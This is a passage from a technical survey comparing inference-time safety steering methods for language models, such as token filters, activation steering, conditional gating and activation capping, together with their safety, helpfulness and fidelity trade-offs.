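At $\alpha = 0.05$ the filter leaves most responses unchanged but makes the model no safer. At $\alpha = 0.45$ it changes more than half of them, or about six responses for each harmful one it removes on HH-RLHF and about thirteen on BeaverTails. The filter intervenes rarely only compared with the other three methods, which changed every response. Some of its changes begin partway through a response. When a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the filtered answer matched the original for the first few lines, then advised against opening them, while the original gave instructions.

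An unnecessary intervention can also make a safe answer unsafe. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to make Molotov cocktails, and the unsteered model declined and suggested legal alternatives. The filter, at $\alpha = 0.25$, rejected a token in the middle of this refusal. The replacement led to a disclaimer about educational purposes and then to a description of the device. This could not happen if the filter used exact values, so the damage from an unnecessary intervention depends on how accurate the value estimates are.

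### Errors in the estimated values

Einbinder and colleagues argue that such errors affect the filter less than they affect a tilt. An error matters to the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas a tilt exponentiates every error. They measure the effect by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no estimate is off by more than $\eta$, the distance between the intended tilt and the actual one is at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.46 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.2$. The filter's worst-case distance depends on how much probability lies near the threshold $c$. It is zero if no token has a value within $\eta$ of $c$, and can reach 1 if every allowed token does.

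To test this, they added random noise to the values at each step, ranging from zero to twice the normal variation of the estimates within a response. Across three datasets and five noise levels, the filter was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 settings. The table below gives the filter's lead in percentage points, with the standard error of each difference in brackets. These standard errors are calculated from the errors they report for each method.

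| Dataset | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.0 (2.7) | 2.0 (2.6) | 5.0 (2.9) | 3.5 (2.9) | 5.5 (2.7) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 14.0 (3.4) | 9.0 (3.3) | 8.5 (3.4) | 2.5 (3.7) | 8.0 (3.7) |
| BeaverTails | 4.0 (3.0) | 2.0 (3.1) | 1.0 (2.9) | −1.0 (3.0) | 2.5 (3.3) |

Only five of the leads exceed two standard errors, four of them on PKU-SafeRLHF. The standard errors are calculated as if the two methods' results were independent. If both methods were run on the same prompts, the true uncertainty may be smaller.

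The results also don't show that the filter is less sensitive to noise. Between no noise and the highest level, its safety rate fell by 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on BeaverTails and rose by 1 on HH-RLHF. Controlled Decoding lost 0, 1.5 and 1.5 points on the same datasets, but Controlled Decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest setting in its sweep, where the theory predicts that errors have little effect. In this test, the filter was safer at the chosen settings, mostly on one dataset, and kept much of that lead when the values were noisy.

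### A filter that acts on activations

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same principle to the model's internal activations. Its method, BRT-Align, borrows the backward reachable tube from the control theory used for aircraft and self-driving cars, where it is the set of states that lead to a crash unless someone intervenes. For a language model, the state $z_t$ is the activation at layer 20 for the latest token, and the equivalent of a crash is text that a classifier rates as more likely offensive than not.

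A small network learns $V(z_t)$, the lowest safety score the response will reach if the model continues by greedy decoding. This is a forecast of the worst point ahead, whereas Einbinder and colleagues' value is the probability of a safe ending. The steering rule, which control engineers call a least-restrictive filter, is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \theta \\ \arg\max_{\|u\| \le R} V(z_t + u) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

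The method adds a vector $u_t$ to the activation only when the forecast is below the threshold $\theta$. To choose $u_t$, it samples random vectors of length up to $R$ and takes the one that most improves the forecast.

Karnik and Bansal tested two versions on five models, with prompts from BeaverTails, RealToxicityPrompts and UltraSafety. The results below are for the version that tracks the worst point in the whole trajectory. The third column covers only prompts that the unsteered model answered offensively. The last column shows the overall rate expected if the method had corrected that share and left every other response inoffensive.

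| Model | Inoffensive, unsteered | Offensive responses corrected | Inoffensive, steered | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 85% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 90.1% | 73% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 92.5% | 69% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 96.1% | 54% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 67% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

Two earlier activation methods corrected only 12% to 48% of the offensive responses. But on every model, the total share of inoffensive responses after steering with BRT-Align is one or two points lower than its correction rate implies, which suggests that it also made some inoffensive responses offensive. This estimate is rough because the correction rates are averages over five training runs, while the totals come from one. On gpt-oss-20b, the newly offensive responses nearly offset the corrected ones.

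The method also acts on many responses that are already safe. On Llama2-7B, its forecast correctly flagged 98% of offensive responses but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. If those rates hold when only 10% of responses are offensive, about seven in ten interventions are unnecessary. Average coherence, measured by similarity to the prompt, fell slightly on Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.545 to 0.518, and barely changed on the two models that were already safest.

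### Steering only some of the tokens

A method can also intervene on only some of the tokens within a response. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply an exponential tilt only where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy. Where entropy is below a threshold, they leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. They reason that a response can go in different directions at uncertain points, while most other tokens only complete a word or phrase.

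They compared this rule with choosing tokens at random, steering only the start of the response, and using attention patterns to find turning points. Entropy worked best overall. Steering only the start was competitive on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but worse on ordinary requests. For nearly all models, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, and the best entropy threshold was about 1.0 throughout. Harmful requests needed steering on a larger share of tokens because they made the models more uncertain.

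The table compares sparse steering with steering every token, on models that had no instruction or safety training. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests and AlpacaEval contains ordinary ones. Skywork is a reward model, and GPT-4o gave scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | Scorer | HEx-PHI, every token | HEx-PHI, sparse | AlpacaEval, every token | AlpacaEval, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 12.86 | 12.66 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
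| | GPT-4o | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| | GPT-4o | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| | GPT-4o | 5.49 | 5.33 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Sparse steering did better in five of six comparisons on ordinary requests, but slightly worse in five of six on harmful ones. Leaving tokens alone therefore seems to protect helpfulness with little loss of safety.

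Steering only a small share of tokens can still change many responses. Steering 20% of a 256-token response, the maximum length in these tests, means about 51 interventions, and changing a single token can change everything after it. Hu and colleagues' rule also steers wherever the model is uncertain, whether or not the text is harmful, so it steers a harmless poem wherever several next words are plausible. The rule reduces the amount of steering but does not limit unnecessary interventions in Einbinder and colleagues' sense.

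Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, choose which tokens to steer at random, adding a steering vector to the activations at each token with probability $p$. On toxic prompts, steering half the tokens of Llama-3.1-8B ($p = 0.5$) kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. Making the model express fear or sadness required steering 70% of tokens to keep over 75% of the effect. They report fluency on Gemma-2 2B, where perplexity and repetition rose steadily as they steered more tokens.

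Random choice did poorly in Hu and colleagues' tests, probably because a tilt affects later text only through the token it selects. A steering vector also changes the activations that later tokens attend to, so it influences even tokens that weren't steered. The total amount of steering may therefore matter more than its position, which would fit Eshraghi and colleagues' finding that the best vector strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. Their main comparison kept the strength fixed, so steering every token more gently might preserve fluency just as well.

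*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) is the most direct test of whether intervening less often improves results. It studies an existing method in which a smaller, aligned model supplies the next token whenever a larger, unaligned one is unsure. Across pairings of nine models, pairs with more frequent intervention performed worse, significantly so on three of six benchmarks, and those with intervention on more than about 20% of tokens generally did badly. But capping the rate at 15% blocked good suggestions along with bad ones, and difficult pairs did even worse.

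The BlendIn paper concludes that frequent intervention results from poor guidance. A bad suggestion leaves the text in a state where the larger model is unsure again, which triggers another suggestion. BlendIn averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and improved results by up to 50% on difficult pairs. This suggests that a low intervention rate is desirable in a safety filter if it comes from accurate value estimates, but that forcing the rate down may not help.

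### When the base model is often unsafe

The case for leaving responses alone is weaker when fewer of them are safe. The table below applies Einbinder and colleagues' bound to different base models. The last column gives the highest threshold that guarantees an unnecessary intervention rate of at most 0.2.

| Base responses that are safe | Bound at $c = 0.5$ | Highest $c$ for a bound of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
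| 95% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 84% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 76% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 29% | 2.45 | 0.08 |

The last row is close to Alpaca-7B, which stayed within Ji and colleagues' safety budget on 29% of prompts. A threshold of 0.08 would be enough with exact values, but it is smaller than the average error of the estimates in Einbinder and colleagues' tests. Conformal calibration would still control the rate of unnecessary interventions, but it would let more harm through and protect only the 29% of responses that were already safe. Most of the others should change, so similarity to the base model's answer no longer indicates quality.

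Einbinder and colleagues did not test this case, since the lowest safety rate on any of their datasets was 76%, on PKU-SafeRLHF. On that dataset, the filter beat Controlled Decoding on safety by its widest margin but did not achieve a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Hu and colleagues' experiments come closer, because their models had no safety training. Steering raised Qwen3-1.7B's Skywork score on harmful requests from −10.27 to 12.66, while its developer's instruction-tuned version scored 7.52. Selective steering can therefore work on a model that starts out unsafe, though steering every token did just as well.

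The filter has another difficulty with such models because, like best-of-N, it can only choose among what the base model proposes. If none of the 40 candidates for the first token begins a refusal, the filter has to steer the answer toward safety at a later token or choose the least dangerous of 40 unsafe candidates.

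## The view that small changes to internal activations cost little

Ordinary activation steering changes every response, including those that were already safe. Its defenders argue that this matters little if the change is small. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this argument and concludes that safety rises roughly in proportion to the steering coefficient, while the loss in helpfulness grows with its square. Halving a small coefficient would then halve the safety gain but reduce the loss in helpfulness to a quarter.

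### From contrasting examples to a scaled vector

Contrastive activation addition, described earlier, averages the differences between activations on opposed prompts. Wolf and colleagues use a close relative. They run 128 pairs of opposed texts through the model, subtract one activation from the other at each layer, and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences are largest:

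$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\| = 1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\langle u,\ h_{\text{good}} - h_{\text{bad}} \rangle^2\big]$$

This vector has length 1, so the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the change to the activation. For example, in two dimensions with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a coefficient of 2 would add $(1.2, 1.6)$. They apply the same coefficient at a range of layers, each with its own vector.

Which activations to compare when computing a steering direction depends on the model. Llama 2 13B Chat refuses harmful requests, so comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a usable direction. The version without safety training agrees to both kinds of request, so the same comparison doesn't give a direction that steers it towards refusing. For that model, Wolf and colleagues instead compare good and bad responses to harmful requests.

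Some steering vectors come from single neurons rather than from contrasting examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took the fixed vector that a single neuron adds to the residual stream and found that such vectors steer about as well as trained methods. Researchers also scale their vectors differently, so a coefficient that is small in one paper may be large in another. Some multiply the vector by the typical length of an activation, so that a coefficient of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself.

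### Why the benefit should grow faster than the cost

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Their proof follows the push to the last layer, where a matrix turns the hidden state into logits. It assumes that the change in the last hidden state grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and that this change separates the two kinds of answer, raising the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin. The odds of an aligned answer then grow at least exponentially with $\alpha$. In terms of the behaviour score $B$, which starts at $B_0$, this gives

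$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\big(s\alpha + \operatorname{artanh}(B_0)\big)$$

where the slope $s$ combines the margin with how strongly the push reaches the last layer. The hyperbolic tangent is close to a straight line in the middle of its range and flattens near −1 and 1.

Helpfulness behaves differently because the vector is unrelated to most questions. Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer, and they assume that on an unrelated question, adding the vector changes the logits of the likely answers at random. Suppose the model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.9, and a coefficient of 1 shifts the log odds by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. The probability of the correct answer becomes 0.937 or 0.845, for an average of 0.891 and a loss of 0.009. At a coefficient of 2, the two probabilities are 0.961 and 0.768, and the average loss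 is 0.036, about four times as much. The linear parts of the gains and losses cancel across questions, which leaves a quadratic loss.

The general result is a cap on the probability of the correct answer, which starts at $P_0$:

$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)\,a\,b\,(1 + k\alpha^2)}$$

The quadratic factor $k$ depends on how large the random changes are. The other two factors describe how tight the cap is. $b$ is the share of probability on the model's most likely tokens, and $a$ measures how evenly the wrong answers divide between those that gain and those that lose relative to the correct answer.

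The table below evaluates both bounds at $s = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $a = b = 1$. The behaviour columns show the lowest score the theorem allows for two starting points.

| Coefficient | Behaviour, starting at −0.5 | Behaviour, starting at −0.98 | Highest accuracy, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.29 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
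| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

A model that starts at −0.5 gives an aligned answer 25% of the time. A coefficient of 2 raises this to at least 95% and lowers the accuracy cap by about 3 points. A model that starts at −0.98 gives an aligned answer only 1% of the time, and it needs a coefficient of about 4 to reach a similar level, which lowers the cap by 12 points. The trade-off is therefore best for models whose behaviour is already mixed. In a model that is already mostly safe, raising the coefficient adds less and less alignment but keeps lowering the accuracy cap.

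### What the bounds leave open

A cap on accuracy doesn't establish that small pushes do little harm, because the true accuracy could be far below it. The cap is also looser than the table suggests. By definition, $a$ can't exceed 0.5, and at that value the caps at coefficients 1, 2 and 10 become 0.94, 0.93 and 0.62. In this example, the theorem proves no loss until the coefficient exceeds 3.2. The theorem also holds with a probability of only 80% if the ten most likely tokens count, and 50% for a question with four options. In the remaining cases, the push moves every wrong answer in the same direction relative to the right one.

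The case for small pushes therefore rests on the assumption of randomness and on experiments. A general argument from KL divergence would not be enough. Entesari and colleagues' approximation implies that, for small vectors, the divergence also grows with the square of the coefficient. But the budget bound described earlier allows the average loss in a given quality to grow with the square root of the divergence, and so in proportion to the coefficient.

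The loss from over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, probably does grow this way. A vector that makes the model more likely to refuse a request for bomb instructions will tend to have the same effect on a question about bomb disposal. Because this effect isn't random, we have no reason to expect it to cancel out. Wolf and colleagues' helpfulness tests, which use multiple-choice and programming questions, would not detect over-refusal.

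Separability is also a strong assumption, because it must hold for every pair of aligned and misaligned answers. Wolf and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows some misclassified answers if the model rarely gives them. This result holds only up to a certain steering coefficient, because strong enough steering can make even a rare bad answer common. That limits their claim that steering can guarantee an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives the general idea some support, reporting that steering works better when the positive and negative activations are well separated. It also finds steering unreliable for behaviours that have no coherent direction.

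### What the experiments found

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist behaviour, and Llama 2 13B Chat towards harmful and racist behaviour. They also ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored behaviour by checking whether the model complied with 100 harmful instructions and agreed with 100 racist statements. A positive score meant that the model showed the behaviour the vector was meant to produce. On both Llama 2 models, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to move every behaviour score from negative to positive. The curves resembled the hyperbolic tangent in the theorem, with fitted slopes between 0.5 and 3.

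They then measured helpfulness with the same vectors, using 100 questions from each of several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The probability of the correct answer was highest near a coefficient of zero and fell on both sides, towards the one in four expected from guessing. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, followed a similar pattern. Wolf and colleagues describe the loss at a coefficient of 2.5 as "still not too great". Their fits correspond to $k$ between about 0.05 and 0.22. For a model that starts at an accuracy of 0.9, with both tightness factors set to 1, accuracy at that coefficient would be between 0.79 and 0.87. A drop to 0.87 is modest, but a drop to 0.79 would be hard to accept in a product.

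Direct measurements supported the randomness assumption better than the separability assumption. On unrelated questions, the logit changes were roughly normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to the coefficient. But the separation between good and bad answers implied a slope of only 0.1 to 0.4, several times lower than the fitted slopes. This measurement used the distance between the two groups' averages, whereas the theorem requires the smallest distance between any two answers. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the estimates differ because behaviour changes mostly within a narrow range of coefficients, while the direct measurement covered the whole range.

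Average safety rose smoothly because different harmful instructions switched behaviour at different coefficients. The model always output its most probable token for these instructions, so each one switched from one behaviour to the other at a single coefficient. A user with one particular request would see no change until the coefficient reached that request's switching point.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) found a similar pattern in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers tested 29 features, which are directions that a separate network had learned to pick out from the model's activations, and varied a steering factor from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, which they called the "sweet spot", accuracy on MMLU changed little for any feature. Outside this range accuracy dropped sharply, and at extreme values the model sometimes became unusable.

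Within the sweet spot, however, some features had systematic side effects. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself increased it by only 3.9%. A knowledge test would not have detected these effects. Other features worked better, such as one for multiple perspectives, which at a factor of 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Anthropic estimated accuracy from only ten samples per question, so small losses within the sweet spot could have gone unnoticed.

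Later in 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported that steering vectors tend to reduce model performance, often significantly, and that many papers either don't measure the loss or underestimate it. Small changes to activations can reduce performance only slightly on some tests, but neither the theory nor these experiments show that this holds in general.

### Pushing only when the prompt calls for it

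If the cost comes mainly from steering harmless prompts, a method can avoid much of it by leaving those prompts alone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, CAST. In its tests, ordinary steering with a refusal vector made a model refuse harmless and harmful prompts alike. CAST adds a second vector, the condition vector $c$, which researchers extract by contrasting safe and unsafe prompts. It doesn't push the model anywhere. It serves as a gate:

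$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if the prompt's match with } c \text{ passes } \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

CAST computes the match by comparing the hidden state at one layer with its projection onto $c$. *PatchBench* (2026) explains that a search on validation data picks the layer, the threshold $\theta$, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. If the gate stays closed, the model answers without refusal steering.

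Most of the side effects therefore depend on the gate's accuracy, because a harmless prompt that opens the gate gets the full change to activations. In the version that *$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* (2026) tested, the search covered only early layers and chose the settings that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. That version also checks the gate only while the model reads the prompt, which saves computation but means the method can't react if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

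AdaSteer varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on and off. It measures where a prompt's activation lies along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness, and converts those positions into a coefficient for each direction. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) often produces an activation far from refusal, so AdaSteer steers it more strongly than an openly harmful request that the model was already likely to refuse.

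AlphaSteer builds the restriction into the vector itself. It computes the push from the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,W P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions that the activations of harmless training prompts occupy, so $Ph$ is close to zero for those prompts and their activations are left almost unchanged. The matrix $W$ is fitted so that $WPh$ is close to the refusal vector for harmful prompts.

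Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmless activations always have the form $(x, 0)$ and a typical harmful one is $(1, 1)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, and $W$ turns a second coordinate of 1 into the refusal vector. Harmless training prompts get no push, however large $\alpha$ is. But a new kind of harmless prompt with activation $(1, 0.3)$ would get 30% of the full push. The protection therefore depends on how well the training prompts cover the harmless requests users will send. Real harmless activations also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so $P$ can remove only the directions in which they vary most.

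### A strength sweep with a gate

CREST, which Gan, Li and Luo introduced in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (August 2026), combines a gate with a variable strength. They designed it for models that have lost some of their safety training after further training on a specialised subject. They found that mixing token probabilities, as their earlier method BlendIn does, can greatly reduce accuracy when a general model guides a specialist. When Qwen3-8B guided a mathematics model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In 84.8% of the wrong answers, the text contained the correct result, but the general model had kept the specialist writing past it and the scoring program picked up a later number. With each of three other guides, accuracy fell by only about 3 points.

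CREST takes only a safety direction from the general model. The specialist first writes a few words without steering, 15 tokens in the code and mathematics tests. A score $s$ between 0 and 1 then measures how much its hidden state resembles those from unsafe outputs, and sets the strength:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s < \tau \\ \sigma\big(10(s - \tau)\big)\,\alpha_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

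The threshold $\tau$ is halfway between the average scores of safe and unsafe examples. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the steering strength jumps from zero to half its maximum when the score reaches the threshold. For prompts that reach it, the method takes the difference between the general model's activations on a safe version of the prompt and on the specialist's opening words. A matrix fitted on 100 example prompts maps this difference into the specialist's activation space. The steering lasts for 50 tokens, and the specialist then finishes the answer without it.

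CREST can still interfere with the stop token, although Gan and colleagues say its design makes this impossible because it never edits token probabilities directly. Changing a hidden state changes the probabilities computed from it, including that of the stop token. The risk is smaller because the steering ends early, and accuracy on GSM8K did not change.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code model. "Insecure code" is the share of 351 test prompts that led to code with a security flaw. The last column gives the change in the share of HumanEval problems solved, from 0.23 without steering.

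| Setting | Insecure code | Change on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.18 | 0 |
| $\alpha_{\max} = 0.8$ | 0.17 | not reported |
| $\alpha_{\max} = 1.2$ (default) | 0.14 | +0.01 |
| $\alpha_{\max} = 1.6$ | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Default strength, $\tau$ fixed at 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

The settings in the last two rows are equally safe. When the prompts selected by the gate were steered more strongly, the model lost about 3 of 114 HumanEval problems, which is within sampling error. When the threshold was lowered so that many more prompts were steered, the model lost most of its programming ability. For this model, the choice of which prompts to steer mattered far more than the steering strength.

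These results don't confirm that the loss of capability is quadratic, since the sweep includes capability figures for only two strengths and both show small changes. They also don't fit the idea that pushes must be small. CREST multiplies its vector by the typical length of a hidden state, so a maximum strength of 1.2 is meant to represent a push slightly longer than the activation, although the translation between models can change the length. On the mathematics model, the share of safe answers was 0.92 without steering and 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94 at the same three strengths. A medical model that was already safe on 99% of prompts stayed at 99%.

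### Capping an activation instead of adding to it

Chen and colleagues apply activation steering to character traits. They extract persona vectors from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and use them to monitor and steer a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the idea to 275 characters that researchers asked models to play, from consultants to ghosts. Subtracting the average activation for these characters from the average for the model's usual helpful persona gives one direction, the Assistant Axis. Models drifted away from the assistant end of this axis in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and they gave harmful answers more often when they had drifted.

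Adding a fixed vector would push the model towards the assistant even when it was already there. Activation capping adds only what is missing:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position on the axis. With $\tau = 5$, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, and one at 7 doesn't move. This addresses a weakness described earlier, that plain addition uses the same coefficient however much of the behaviour the model is already showing.

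The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Without capping, the models in the study, which also included Gemma 2 27B, gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks, so a 60% cut would still let about a quarter to a third of them succeed.

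Two details make it less certain that there was no loss of capability. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the best one using the same jailbreaks and capability tests, which favours a combination that scored well by chance. They also added up the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

The cap also affects ordinary responses. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of role-playing and ordinary answers, which is roughly where the average ordinary answer lies. If ordinary answers spread evenly around that average, about half would get at least a slight push. Capping is therefore much less effective at preventing unnecessary interventions than a gate that stays closed on most prompts, even though each push may be small.

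### Whether strength works like a dial

All these methods assume that a longer vector produces more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He used gradient descent to learn a single direction that steers a language model for four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. Each task has its own coefficient, at which the vector steers for that task alone. Increasing the coefficient therefore changes which behaviour the model shows, rather than how much of it.

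In another experiment, he learned two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but adding them together steers it toward an unrelated third task. So adding a safety vector to a politeness vector won't necessarily make a model both safe and polite.

These results show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, but not that this happens with ordinary steering vectors. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so we can't infer from his example how often such vectors arise by chance. He accepts that some directions may be linear and that simple steering often works well. A defender of the usual methods could reply that vectors computed from contrasting examples are more natural than ones designed to surprise. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to exclude his examples, and that learned vectors steer better than averaged ones.

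Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives a reason to doubt that vectors that steer well represent the concepts they are named after. He tested 950 concepts and four steering methods on a small Gemma model, and checked whether each vector broke down into the features that a separate network had linked to the same concept. The match was no better than chance. However, the separate network may have missed or mislabelled some features, so the vectors may still represent their concepts.

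Wolf and colleagues' theorems are still valid, because they apply only where their assumptions hold. Hewitt's vector breaks those assumptions, because its effect at the last layer must change in kind as the coefficient grows. Almost any vector has a nearly linear effect when the coefficient is small enough, as with any smooth function. But the theory doesn't predict how small it must be, and the effect could stop being nearly linear before the vector has made the model noticeably safer.

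A developer who uses one fixed coefficient can deal with this by testing the model at that coefficient. AdaSteer, AlphaSteer, CREST and activation capping are harder to check because they change activations by different amounts on different prompts. A test at maximum strength may not show what happens at half strength, so their evaluations need to cover the full range of strengths that real prompts produce.

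## What closeness to the base model should mean

The four views use different measures of fidelity. Researchers who set a budget use KL divergence. Einbinder and colleagues compare pairs of responses by embedding similarity and count how many stay identical. Researchers who steer activations mostly score the text itself for fluency, repetition or coherence. These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders, so a claim that one method stays closer to the base model depends on the measure used.

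### How the measures disagree

Suppose the base model has four possible answers to a prompt, including two wordings of the same good answer. Policy 1 always words the good answer the same way, while policy 2 uses both wordings but refuses more often.

| Answer | Base model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, first wording | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Good answer, second wording | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 |
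| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Neither policy is safer than the base model. Someone who asks the question once would get the same quality of answer from policy 1 as from the base model, but policy 2 gives 18 more refusals per hundred answers. Most users would therefore prefer policy 1.

The next table assumes an embedding similarity of 1 for identical answers, 0.9 for the two paraphrases and 0.4 for answers with different meanings. The second column compares two independent samples from the base model.

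| Measure | Base model, resampled | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence between meanings | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Average similarity to a base answer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Policy 2 is closer to the base model by KL divergence and total variation, but policy 1 is closer by the two measures that account for meaning. Policy 2 is more varied than the base model by the simple diversity score in the last row, but only because it refuses more.

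KL divergence compares the probability of each answer separately, so a switch between paraphrases counts as much as a switch between opposite answers. One can split it into a part for meaning and a part for wording:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{meanings}) + \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{wordings} \mid \text{meaning } m)\big]$$

Policy 1's divergence from the base model comes entirely from wording, and policy 2's comes entirely from meaning. The chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues prefer to KL, doesn't separate wording from meaning either. It is 0.45 for policy 1 and 0.34 for policy 2. To measure only the change in meaning, a researcher has to group responses that mean the same thing, which is easy with four answers but hard with real text.

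Total variation also ignores meaning, but it gives a more direct guarantee. If the distance is 0.18, the rate of any kind of failure can rise by at most 18 percentage points. The distance is also the smallest share of answers that can differ when the two models' outputs are paired. KL divergence implies a similar guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, which caps total variation at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but this cap is useless from 2 nats upward because it reaches 1. On long answers, small changes at every token soon bring total variation close to its maximum of 1, where it can no longer distinguish moderate from extreme steering.

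*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a distance that accounts for meaning. Given a distance between each pair of outcomes, the Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into another. In the paper's example, models describe a picture of a small cat. The base model favours "cat", one trained model favours "kitten", and another favours "table". KL divergence is infinite for both trained models when their probabilities don't overlap with the base model's, but the Wasserstein distance is smaller for "kitten" because it is closer in meaning to "cat".

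In the four-answer example, suppose the distance between paraphrases is 0.1 and the distance between answers with different meanings is 1. If we multiply the probability moved by these distances, policy 1 is 0.045 from the base model and policy 2 is 0.18 from it. Policy 1 stays closer as long as the distance between paraphrases is below 0.4. If all different answers are 1 apart, the result is total variation.

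Na and colleagues used this distance as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where it outperformed KL and related divergences, but they applied it to the next token rather than to whole responses. Swapping two words that appear in similar contexts may add little to the distance, even if the swap would reverse an instruction.

### Two samples from the same model already differ

Two answers from the base model have an average similarity of only 0.85. Policy 2's average is 0.76, so random variation accounts for most of its 0.24 shortfall from a perfect score. Any similarity score for independently sampled responses needs this baseline for comparison.

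In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn the comparison into a test. They draw $k$ responses before a change to the prompt or model and $k$ after it. They then compare the similarities between pairs of original responses with the similarities between original and new responses. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL, between these two sets of similarities.

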